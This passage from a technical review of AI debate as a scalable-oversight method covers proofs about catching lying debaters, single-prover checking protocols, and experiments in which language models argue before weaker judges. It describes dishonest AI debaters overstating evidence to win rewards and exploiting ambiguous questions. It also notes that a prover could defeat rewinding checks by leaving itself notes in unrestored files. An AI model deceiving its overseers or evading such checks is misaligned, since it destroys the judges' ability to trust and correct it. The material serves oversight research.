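- B can't be empty, because the agreed rule turns correct answers into a correct verdict.
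- Reversing her answers in B would make them all correct, and so would change the verdict. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1.
- All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because she passed the check in step 3. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer again, one level down. The chance that this happens at every level is at least 1/ρ^d, and in that case the person at the end disagrees with her. If she fails a check along the way, she loses earlier.

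With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. The judge can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses any run. About 190 runs catch a lie with 95% probability, since (63/64)¹⁹⁰ is about 0.05. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom, and people judge about one in 5,000 of them over 190 runs.

Rejecting Alice after a single loss is fair only because she never loses when she is honest. Theorem 4.1 guarantees this if she can split every claim she meets, answer every sub-claim correctly, and keep the fragility at or below ρ at every split. Her work is moderate because she answers only the sub-claims on the path the debate follows, which total 297 in a three-level run.

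Requiring that an honest Alice never lose leaves no room for mistakes, however. If people disagree with her last answer in 1% of runs, she gets through 190 runs without a loss only 15% of the time. The judge could allow her a few losses, but would then have to tell an honest debater who loses 1% of runs from a liar who may lose only 1.6%, which takes more than 4,000 runs. If the honest debater also loses 1.6% of runs, the theorem no longer guarantees that the judge can tell them apart, however many runs there are.

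### What changes for Bob

Li and colleagues call their protocol FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity. It works for the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees:

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the sub-claims | Bob, with probabilities | Alice, with true or false |
| Effect of a fragile argument | Alice's honest payoff shrinks | Alice loses at once |
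| Questions covered by soundness | Nearly all of a pool, on average | Every question |
| Honest Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

The improvements all come from Bob's sampling, which depends on the argument's structure and Alice's stated answers, not on whether he can judge the sub-claims himself. He therefore needs no training against a particular opponent and no pool of questions for tuning his estimates. The saving in computation is large when a claim is split into many sub-claims. With 99 sub-claims, the bound on Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate contains a factor of 2²⁹⁷, or about 10⁸⁹.

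A short program that solves the linear program and draws random numbers could play Bob's part, so he doesn't have to be an AI system. A more capable Bob can still help. For example, if he knows that a journal has retracted one of the 66 papers, he can pick that paper instead of drawing at random. This can't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins whatever he does.

The same possibility means that random sampling isn't a dominant strategy for Bob in the strict sense. If Alice always lies about the same 17 papers, he would do better to pick one of those 17 every time. Theorem 4.2 establishes that one fixed strategy has a guaranteed chance of catching any liar. That guarantee is what matters for safety, and prover-estimator debate has no strategy that provides it.

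Honesty is the best policy only on questions that have a stable argument, though Li and colleagues also write that it is best on each individual question. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. An honest Alice reports 50 and loses immediately. If she reports 66, the smallest count that passes the check when the limit is 4, only 16 of her answers are false, and she wins a debate with one split about 76% of the time. She could also deny the claim, report 66 papers against it, and win about 74% of the time. Many repetitions would expose both lies, but if a developer used the result of each single debate as a training reward, Alice would learn to overstate her evidence in close cases.

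The reward for honesty is also no easier to detect than before. For a stable argument with ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar in the worst case loses only 1/64 more debates than an honest Alice. Prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest payoff of 1/256 of the final stake for the same argument.

FBS debate deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument that is too fragile, even a correct one. The false primality argument with ten intervals has a fragility of 10, so Alice loses. But an honest proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a fragility of 1,000, so Alice loses with that too. The new protocol therefore doesn't help with the long, fragile proofs that worried Barnes.

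### A limit for every protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on these arguments. To make the result as strong as possible, they favour the judge by assuming that Bob is honest and merging the two into a single *checker*, which sees the whole tree of sub-claims from the start. The checker can discuss the tree with Alice for as long as it likes and ask the oracle O up to m questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

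Theorem 5.1 covers trees in which the claims at the bottom all ask different questions and, when every answer is correct, every split has a fragility of at least ρ. For any such checker, there is a second oracle O′ that reverses the verdict on the main claim but satisfies

|P[checker accepts with O] − P[checker accepts with O′]| ≤ m/ρ^d.

In other words, a checker that asks too few questions treats a true claim and a false one almost alike.

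The 50-to-49 vote shows why. Suppose a checker reads five of the papers. However it chooses them, at least one of the 50 supporting papers has at most a 10% chance of being read. If people would actually judge that paper to be flawed, the main claim is false, but at least 90% of the time the checker never reads that paper. The general proof finds a whole block of questions that the checker is unlikely to check. It then shows that the fragility of the levels multiplies, which gives ρ^d for a tree with d splits.

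The checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε under both oracles. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 95% reliability requires at least 58 questions. FBS debate uses about 190, so a better protocol could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three. The bound applies to each tree, not just the worst one of its size, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal.

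The assumption that the questions all differ is necessary, because if 99 sub-claims were the same question, one answer would settle them all.

The theorem limits the total work of checking but puts little limit on how much of it people have to do, because m counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore consistent with the theorem, although it needs only one human answer, with Bob predicting all the others. Bob could also save human effort in FBS debate by holding the 190 debates against copies of Alice, predicting the final human verdict in each, and bringing to the judge only a debate he expects to win.

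In their introduction, Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box model of human judgement, which all earlier theory of debate shares. Their proof depends heavily on this model, which lets O′ reverse people's verdicts on any block of papers without changing any other verdict. Real judgements are more closely connected, since someone who rejects one paper because of a faulty survey will probably reject others that use the same survey. A protocol that exploited such connections might need fewer questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the proof of IP = PSPACE would require, but they leave open milder ways of relaxing the black-box assumption.

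Their closing discussion also mentions that Bob might get around the theorem by exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power. In the proof, Alice behaves under O′ exactly as she would under O, however hard that is. A real Alice might not be able to, so the theorem doesn't show that the black-box model is the only obstacle.

### Doing without an opponent

Chen and colleagues proposed in July 2026 to drop the second debater. They criticise some of debate's assumptions, above all that one of the two systems is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues make this objection more strongly in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). They write that debate in effect gives the judge a powerful ally, but that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI model can be trusted.

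This is a serious objection to doubly-efficient debate, where only Bob can find the wrong entry in a long record, so the judge learns nothing if he stays silent. The objection is much weaker against the later FBS debate protocol when arguments are stable, because a judge who distrusts Bob can do the sampling with a computer.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover method can work for every computation. The proof concerns a random oracle, a function whose answers are independent coin flips fixed in advance. For any running time t, a judge cannot check some t-step computations with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the judge and the prover exchange many messages, the judge has plenty of computing time, or cheating provers can make only a limited number of queries.

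The reason is similar to the one for the 50 papers. Suppose a result depends on a million answers, and changing any one of them would reverse it. If a prover changes one answer, a judge who checks 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of seeing the changed one. In Li and colleagues' terms, such a result has a fragility of one million.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They argue, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do for their Lipschitz condition, that a result doesn't mean much if a few human mistakes could reverse it. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

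Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. Alice, now the only prover, runs the whole computation and lists every question to O with its answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing it later.
2. She proves that she has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the output she claims. A standard cryptographic protocol does this without the judge reading the list.
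3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to O.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 2/ε checks miss the errors is at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. With ε = 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, regardless of the list's length.

The fingerprint is safe only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against unlimited provers, but there the judge's computing time grows with ε × ℓ × D, where ℓ is the number of oracle questions and D is the depth of the circuit. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, the product is again a million, so the judge needs fewer human answers but saves little computing time.

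### Robustness and fragility

An ε-robust computation has a fragility ρ of at most 1/ε, as Li and colleagues point out. Changing its output takes more than εℓ wrong answers, so every sensitive block has more than εℓ members. Giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ) therefore satisfies the dual program, and these weights add up to 1/ε.

The converse fails because robustness gives every answer equal weight. Suppose the example of 99 papers, with 66 in favour, also requires the data set to be reliable. The fragility rises only from 3.9 to 4.9, since Bob can check the data set about a fifth of the time. But a single wrong answer out of 100 can now change the output, so ε must be below 1%, and the judge would need more than 200 checks to verify 100 answers. Redundancy would fix this. If the computation uses 33 different wordings of the question about the data set and takes the majority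 answer, at least 17 of its 132 answers must be wrong to change the output, and 17 random checks are enough.

Equal sampling wastes some checks even for the plain majority vote. A judge who picks from all 99 papers needs 13 checks to reduce the chance of missing a lie to 9%. Bob needs only eight, because he ignores the 33 papers that Alice counts against her own claim.

A more important difference is that FBS debate tests the argument's stability, while the protocol of Chen and colleagues assumes it. The assumed robustness is a property of the *true* answers, which the judge doesn't know. If 49 papers support the assumption under debate, Alice can falsely report 50, and a random check will probably miss the single lie. That protocol excludes this case by assuming that nobody will use it on such a close vote. In FBS debate, Bob measures the fragility of the answers Alice has stated, so she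 would lose with 50 and would have to tell at least 17 lies to pass. An unstable question can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee against a dishonest one.

FBS debate also lets Alice split claims as she goes, whereas the single-prover protocols need the entire computation as an explicit circuit before they start. Chen and colleagues list this requirement among their open problems, since developers will also want to check tasks they don't know how to carry out. Chen and colleagues also don't know which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

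### Oracles that can do more

In the other case where Chen and colleagues need only one prover, the oracle O must be a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), but the computation is unrestricted. Alice commits to a polynomial G that encodes her questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point u and uses a single query to check whether F(u) = O(G(u)).

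One query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. With a million steps, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false F passes with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

Anyone can turn a database into such an oracle with a standard formula, but the value at a random point depends on all the entries, so someone trustworthy has to compute it. The method has the same weakness as IP = PSPACE when applied to human judgement, because a random point almost never corresponds to a question a person could answer. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might include some human judgements.

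Another way around the impossibility result is to have the oracle sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mainly studies whether a judge can check a result without seeing confidential data, such as medical records. It also shows that if each answer carries a digital signature that nobody can forge, a single prover can convince a fast judge of the result of any computation, robust or not. For example, a laboratory could sign its test results, and a doctor could sign each judgement about a patient.

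The signer has to be trustworthy. When signatures certify human judgements, they save the judge's time but not the human effort that debate is supposed to reduce. Alice can't predict a signature, so a person must answer every question in the computation. In the review of 5,000 studies on caffeine, people would have to assess and sign all 5,000.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues still require the computation to be robust but remove the cryptography. They rely on a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

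Alice again writes a full record of the computation, this time in an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places. She doesn't send it to the judge, who wants to read only a few positions. If the judge asked for these in turn, Alice could adapt each reply to the earlier questions. The judge therefore saves her state just after she finishes the record and restores it before each question. No reply can then depend on the other questions, which makes cheating as hard as if she had fixed the entire record in advance. Barnes and colleagues used copies of a debater for a similar purpose in cross-examination.

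The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The judge has to read through the circuit only once. After that, each check takes about 1/ε oracle queries, and its running time grows with the length of the input and output but hardly at all with the size of the computation. An honest Alice does only a constant factor more work than the computation itself, plus a small extra term.

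Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, in a variation on the 2018 debate paper's experiment. The oracle was a classifier that takes only six bright pixels from an image and outputs whether they look like a given digit. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels and took the majority answer. In the largest version, direct evaluation needed about 67 million oracle answers. The judge needed around 80 and took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. For computations with fewer than about seven million queries, the judge would have finished sooner by running them directly.

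The experiment used a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result, which is less than one in a trillion. Random checks with about 76 queries, the typical number, can achieve this only if at least 30% of the oracle's answers would have to be wrong to change the result. A majority vote over random glimpses of a clear digit meets this condition. The experiment shows that the protocol works and how many queries it needs, but it can't show whether legal or scientific judgements are nearly as robust.

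Rewinding also requires control over everything the prover can remember. If Alice can write a note to a file that the judge doesn't restore, she can find out which positions the judge has already asked about, and the proof of soundness no longer applies.

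## Prompted language models debating before a weaker judge

The quickest way to try debate on real systems is to prompt language models to debate and compare the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, recount that early debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. In a later study, skilled human debaters helped the judge, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

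### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from language models on a hidden-passage task, in which the debaters can read a text and the judge cannot. The texts were science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one:

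1. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, with quotations from the story.
2. A program looks for each quotation in the story and marks it as verified if the words match.
3. The debaters read each other's arguments and write two more rounds.
4. The judge, who has instructions to trust only verified quotations, picks an answer.

In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The model could write up to 300 words a round, and the judge could ask it questions.

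In the main results, GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, was both debater and judge. The model judge was therefore weaker than the debaters only because it did not have the story. Twenty-one people also acted as judges on 47 questions.

| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | At least 89% |

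The human figure in the last row comes from the people who tested the original data set. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the model judge did no better than chance on its own. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between that judge and one who reads the story, and consultancy about 13%.

Debate accuracy rose further, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence. If six judges were each right 88% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time, so these judges' errors were close to independent. It is unclear whether pooling mainly corrects the judges' mistakes or those of the honest debaters.

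### What the quotations do

In one sample argument, a debater claims that the narrator of a story does not regard a character called Ildwar Gorb as a hero, and quotes the narrator saying that he "wasn't buying it". The judge hasn't read the story but can rely on the quotation without trusting the debater, because it has been verified. Neither side can fake a verified quotation, just as neither could fake a pixel in the 2018 photograph game. Khan and colleagues note that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

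They also tested the quotations and the arguments separately. Compared with the standard debate, the judge was less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and more accurate when they could quote but not argue. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, and the judge's gain came from the evidence the two sides selected.

Longer debates didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as the debate went on. Letting judges ask questions didn't change human judges' accuracy and made model judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that pointing out flaws in the opponent's answer may give no advantage on this task, although it is a central part of debate.

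The opponent still matters, because it can supply the evidence the other side leaves out. A judge who hears only a consultant and sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in the main test. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

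In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. When people still judged wrongly, it was usually (in 67% of cases) because the honest debater had quoted badly, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question. In 26% of these cases, quotations could hardly have shown the right answer.

### Selecting for persuasion

More persuasive debaters could make a judge more accurate or mislead it more often. Khan and colleagues tested this mainly by using best-of-N sampling to make debaters more persuasive. A debater writes, for example, 16 versions of its argument. Another model, which like the judge can't see the story, reads each version next to a dummy reply and estimates how likely it would be to side with the debater. The debater then uses the version with the highest estimate. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a developer could also use it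 on questions that nobody can check.

They compared 20 debaters using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 versions, had a rating of 141. The scale set Claude 2.1, writing a single version, at zero. This rating difference means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 69% of debates between the two.

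When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. Being persuasive helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. But in consultancy, selection helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

This is encouraging for debate, but part of the trend may reflect better reading rather than better persuasion. The choice of model affected the ratings more than the sampling did. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, and made up fewer. A model that understands a story well is more likely to find the decisive line, which mostly helps the honest side.

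The ratings also depend on who is judging. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But model judges had rated those two debaters 139 points apart, and human judges' results with them were very similar.

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect with different models. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most persuasive of four versions of its argument, its rating rose but the judge's accuracy didn't change much. The judge was somewhat more accurate with higher-rated debaters when it couldn't see the text, but in other settings its accuracy varied little with the debaters' ratings.

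### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the questions covered school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions, college-level exams and very difficult science. The ninth task used questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for both answers over three rounds, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. These models date from early 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times.

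Debate beat consultancy on every task. The comparison with the judge answering alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden | Debate against judge alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

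Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helps little or not at all when no information is hidden from the judge. The one positive result is weak evidence, because with four judges the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19% if debate had no effect and the tests were independent. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

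Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier trials. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge on ten public benchmarks, debate did worse than the best simple prompting method on all but TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 debaters, including on general exam questions.

One explanation is that a judge who can see the whole question can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debaters. The judge also has no equivalent of a verified quotation to settle the dispute. Khan and colleagues found that on the hardest science questions, the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case.

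Models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, particularly on exam questions. Developers train models to be honest, and prompting did not reliably overcome this. If the dishonest side always concedes, the judge is right every time without needing any skill, so concessions inflate the measured accuracy of debate. Khan and colleagues preferred the stories partly because a long text offers plausible quotations for both answers, which made concessions rarer.

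### Contested claims about COVID-19

People who judge debates about a public controversy often have strong opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim unaided, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then judged it again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with reference sources to cite, and the judge could question them.

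| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy harmed the mainstream group but appeared to help the sceptics, for whom the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

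The seven-point gain is much smaller than the 28 points that people gained from debates about stories. One likely reason is that each story contained enough information to settle the question, while a cited study may be only partly relevant to a claim. The human trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the arguments, because no group read the sources without them.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges. By default, the models were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same as human judges. Models that took on the beliefs and background of a particular person were right 78.5% of the time.

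### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Most of the headline gains compare debate with consultancy, so they depend on how good a baseline consultancy is. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, *b* the chance when it is wrong, and π the share of sessions in which it is right. Then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b).

With π = 1/2, this becomes 1/2 + (a − b)/2. A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, however much the consultant knows. So does any judge whom falsehoods persuade as easily as truths. In the experiments behind *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people had little confidence in their own answers, language models persuaded them of truths and falsehoods equally well. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but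 participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers.

The results of Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much the half-and-half rule matters. Combining their subgroups, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. They had started at about 62% in both cases. If judges reacted in the same way whatever the mix, their accuracy would be:

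| Share of sessions in which the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 77% |

Judge accuracy with debate was 70.1%, so debate's advantage over consultancy would disappear once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. If the consultant were right 85% of the time, the judge would do even better by accepting every answer without considering the arguments.

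Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and they also tried a more natural version. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer the same model gives when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. A model's honest advice can clearly be useful. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) had already found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people alone, in a set-up that Kenton and colleagues describe as similar to open consultancy.

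But judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In *open debate*, where a second debater opposes the model's chosen answer, judges rejected a much larger share of the wrong choices and a slightly larger share of the right ones. This lowered overall accuracy on the hidden-article tasks because the model was right so often.

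The better method therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an answer from a usually reliable model may do better with open consultancy. In training, however, catching mistakes matters more, because a judge who approves the model's mistakes would reinforce them. The half-and-half rule represents the worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That makes it a reasonable stress test, but beating it doesn't show that debate adds anything to what the judge already knows. The judge's unaided accuracy is a better baseline for that.

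### A wider gap between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the success of debate changes as this gap grows. They paired many models as judges and debaters, gave each model an Elo rating for each role, and compared these ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers.

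On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no more likely to mislead the judge. Results were similar for questions about stories and formal logic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, capability made little difference in either role. A simple explanation for the debater results is that the same model argues both sides, so a more capable model strengthens both the lie and its refutation.

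Engels and colleagues found that stronger debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge's accuracy. They call this promising, because a good judge may remain effective against very persuasive debaters. It is less promising than the result from Khan and colleagues, whose judge became more accurate with stronger debaters.

Engels and colleagues estimate from the fitted trends that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. Their other three oversight games succeeded between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time at the same gap, but random play almost never wins those games, so the comparison doesn't favour debate.

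The 51.7% is extrapolated, not measured. It assumes the trends stay linear and allows a chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model. It also relies on Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly measure what people like. Still, the figure gives no reason to expect that prompted debate will let a weak judge oversee much more capable models.

### What these debates left out

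The games in these experiments had much simpler rules than the protocols in the theorems:

| Study | Splitting into sub-claims | Final claim the judge can check | Cross-examination | Debaters state probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No | No, but a program verifies quotations | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No, but a program verifies quotations on three tasks | No | No |
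| Engels and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | No, but debaters cite sources | No | No |

In all four studies, the judge ruled on the whole transcript instead of one small disputed part. Some judges in Khan and colleagues' study and the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study could ask the debaters questions. This differs from cross-examination as Barnes and colleagues defined it, because the debater who answers has seen the rest of the debate. Human judges in both studies stated their confidence, but the debaters did not have to.

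Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, and some of the errors involved these missing features. Twelve of the debates were about formal logic, such as whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous, given a list of rules. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning. A judge that had to check only the disputed inference might have done better, because the rest of the transcript could not have affected its decision.

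The other 12 were about popular misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Cross-examination could stop a debater from switching between readings, but it couldn't determine which one the question's writer intended. Kenton and colleagues left debate with cross-examination to future work.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a review in which a person questions a single model about one fixed claim and accepts the claim only after enough small checks have passed. For example, if the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the records.

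Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often such a review accepts a false claim, whatever the model outputs, if someone can bound the error rate of each check. Even with this guarantee, the checks can take a lot of work. If the schedule has 50 requirements and violates only one, the organiser needs about 150 independent random checks to find the violation with 95% probability, three times as many as checking every requirement once.

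The experiments replaced the human questioner with a second language model and used very hard exam questions. For some pairs of models but not for others, the answers that the questioner accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected the answer most of the time. The proof doesn't cover these trials, because nobody can yet bound how often a language model will judge a false claim to be true.

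## Whether search and training produce the play the theorems assume

The theorems assume that debaters play well, but they give no method for producing such debaters. In a small game, a computer can find strong moves by search. Irving and colleagues used search in 2018 for debates about images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Debates in ordinary language are far too large to search, so debaters have to learn to play well.

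### Pixels chosen by search

In the MNIST game, only the debaters see the full image. One names the right digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing one bright pixel to the judge until it has four or six. The judge is a neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from random bright pixels. It scores every digit, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

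This judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

A program chose the untrained debaters' moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it explored 10,000 continuations of the game and ran the judge on the pixels at the end of each one. It then made the move it had explored most often. This only approximates optimal play, because the search can't cover every possible game when a digit with 100 bright pixels allows nearly a trillion different sequences of six.

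The scoring favored the liar. The program played every image against all nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies worked. If each lie had worked independently with 50% probability, the honest side would have won about one image in 500.

But the liar did have to name its digit before the first pixel. In a second version it didn't, and it won whenever the judge's top score went to any wrong digit. The honest side did much worse:

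| Version | Honest side moves first | Liar moves first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pixels, lie named in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Six pixels, lie not named | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| Four pixels, lie named in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| Four pixels, lie not named | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The rules allowed debaters to show only bright pixels, so even with better search, an honest debater couldn't have refuted this lie by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

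The search also needed a judge that it could consult without limit. It ran the judge on 10,000 continuations for each of a game's six moves, or 60,000 times per game. The program played three games for each of the nine lies, so it ran the judge about 1.6 million times per image. The experiment therefore shows what happens when debaters can predict their judge perfectly. Debaters who face a person have to learn what persuades people from far fewer verdicts.

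### When the best strategy is a wrong answer

Stronger play helps only if the rules favour the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) examines when they do, using feature debate, a general model based on the pixel game. In this model, the world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer and then reveals N facts, one per turn. Debaters can choose which facts to reveal but can't lie about them. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, except that the judge ignores why a debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

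If the answer depends on at most N facts, optimal play gives the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them. With one more relevant fact, the result can be almost as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if ten separate facts all hold, and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of holding. All ten hold, but each debater has only nine turns. The honest debater reveals nine of the facts, while the liar spends its turns on irrelevant ones. The judge still gives the claim a 1% chance, because the tenth fact is missing. Two debaters who play optimally will both answer "1%" from the start, since the judge will end up believing that.

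Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. They also describe two other ways optimal play can go wrong.

In an unstable debate, every new fact changes the judge's mind. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and the judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being on, when in fact all ten are. Before the debate, the judge gives "odd" a 9% chance. The figure rises to 92% after the debaters reveal one switch, falls to 7% after two, and keeps swinging until they have revealed all ten. If the debate stops early, the verdict depends on who spoke last.

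A liar can also stall by revealing unlikely problems with the true answer. The honest side has to spend a turn answering each one with an equally unlikely fix, as the traveller's debater had to do by mentioning expedited passports. A liar with enough of these problems can use up all the honest side's turns, and it needs fewer problems if each takes several facts to explain away.

Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each side then does best by presenting its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. But the debate still has to be long enough for the truth to win. Suppose the judge starts undecided, ten pieces of evidence each double the odds of the truth, and three pieces each multiply the odds of the lie by four. After three rounds the odds are 8 to 1 against the truth. They are even after six rounds and 16 to 1 in favour of the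 truth after ten.

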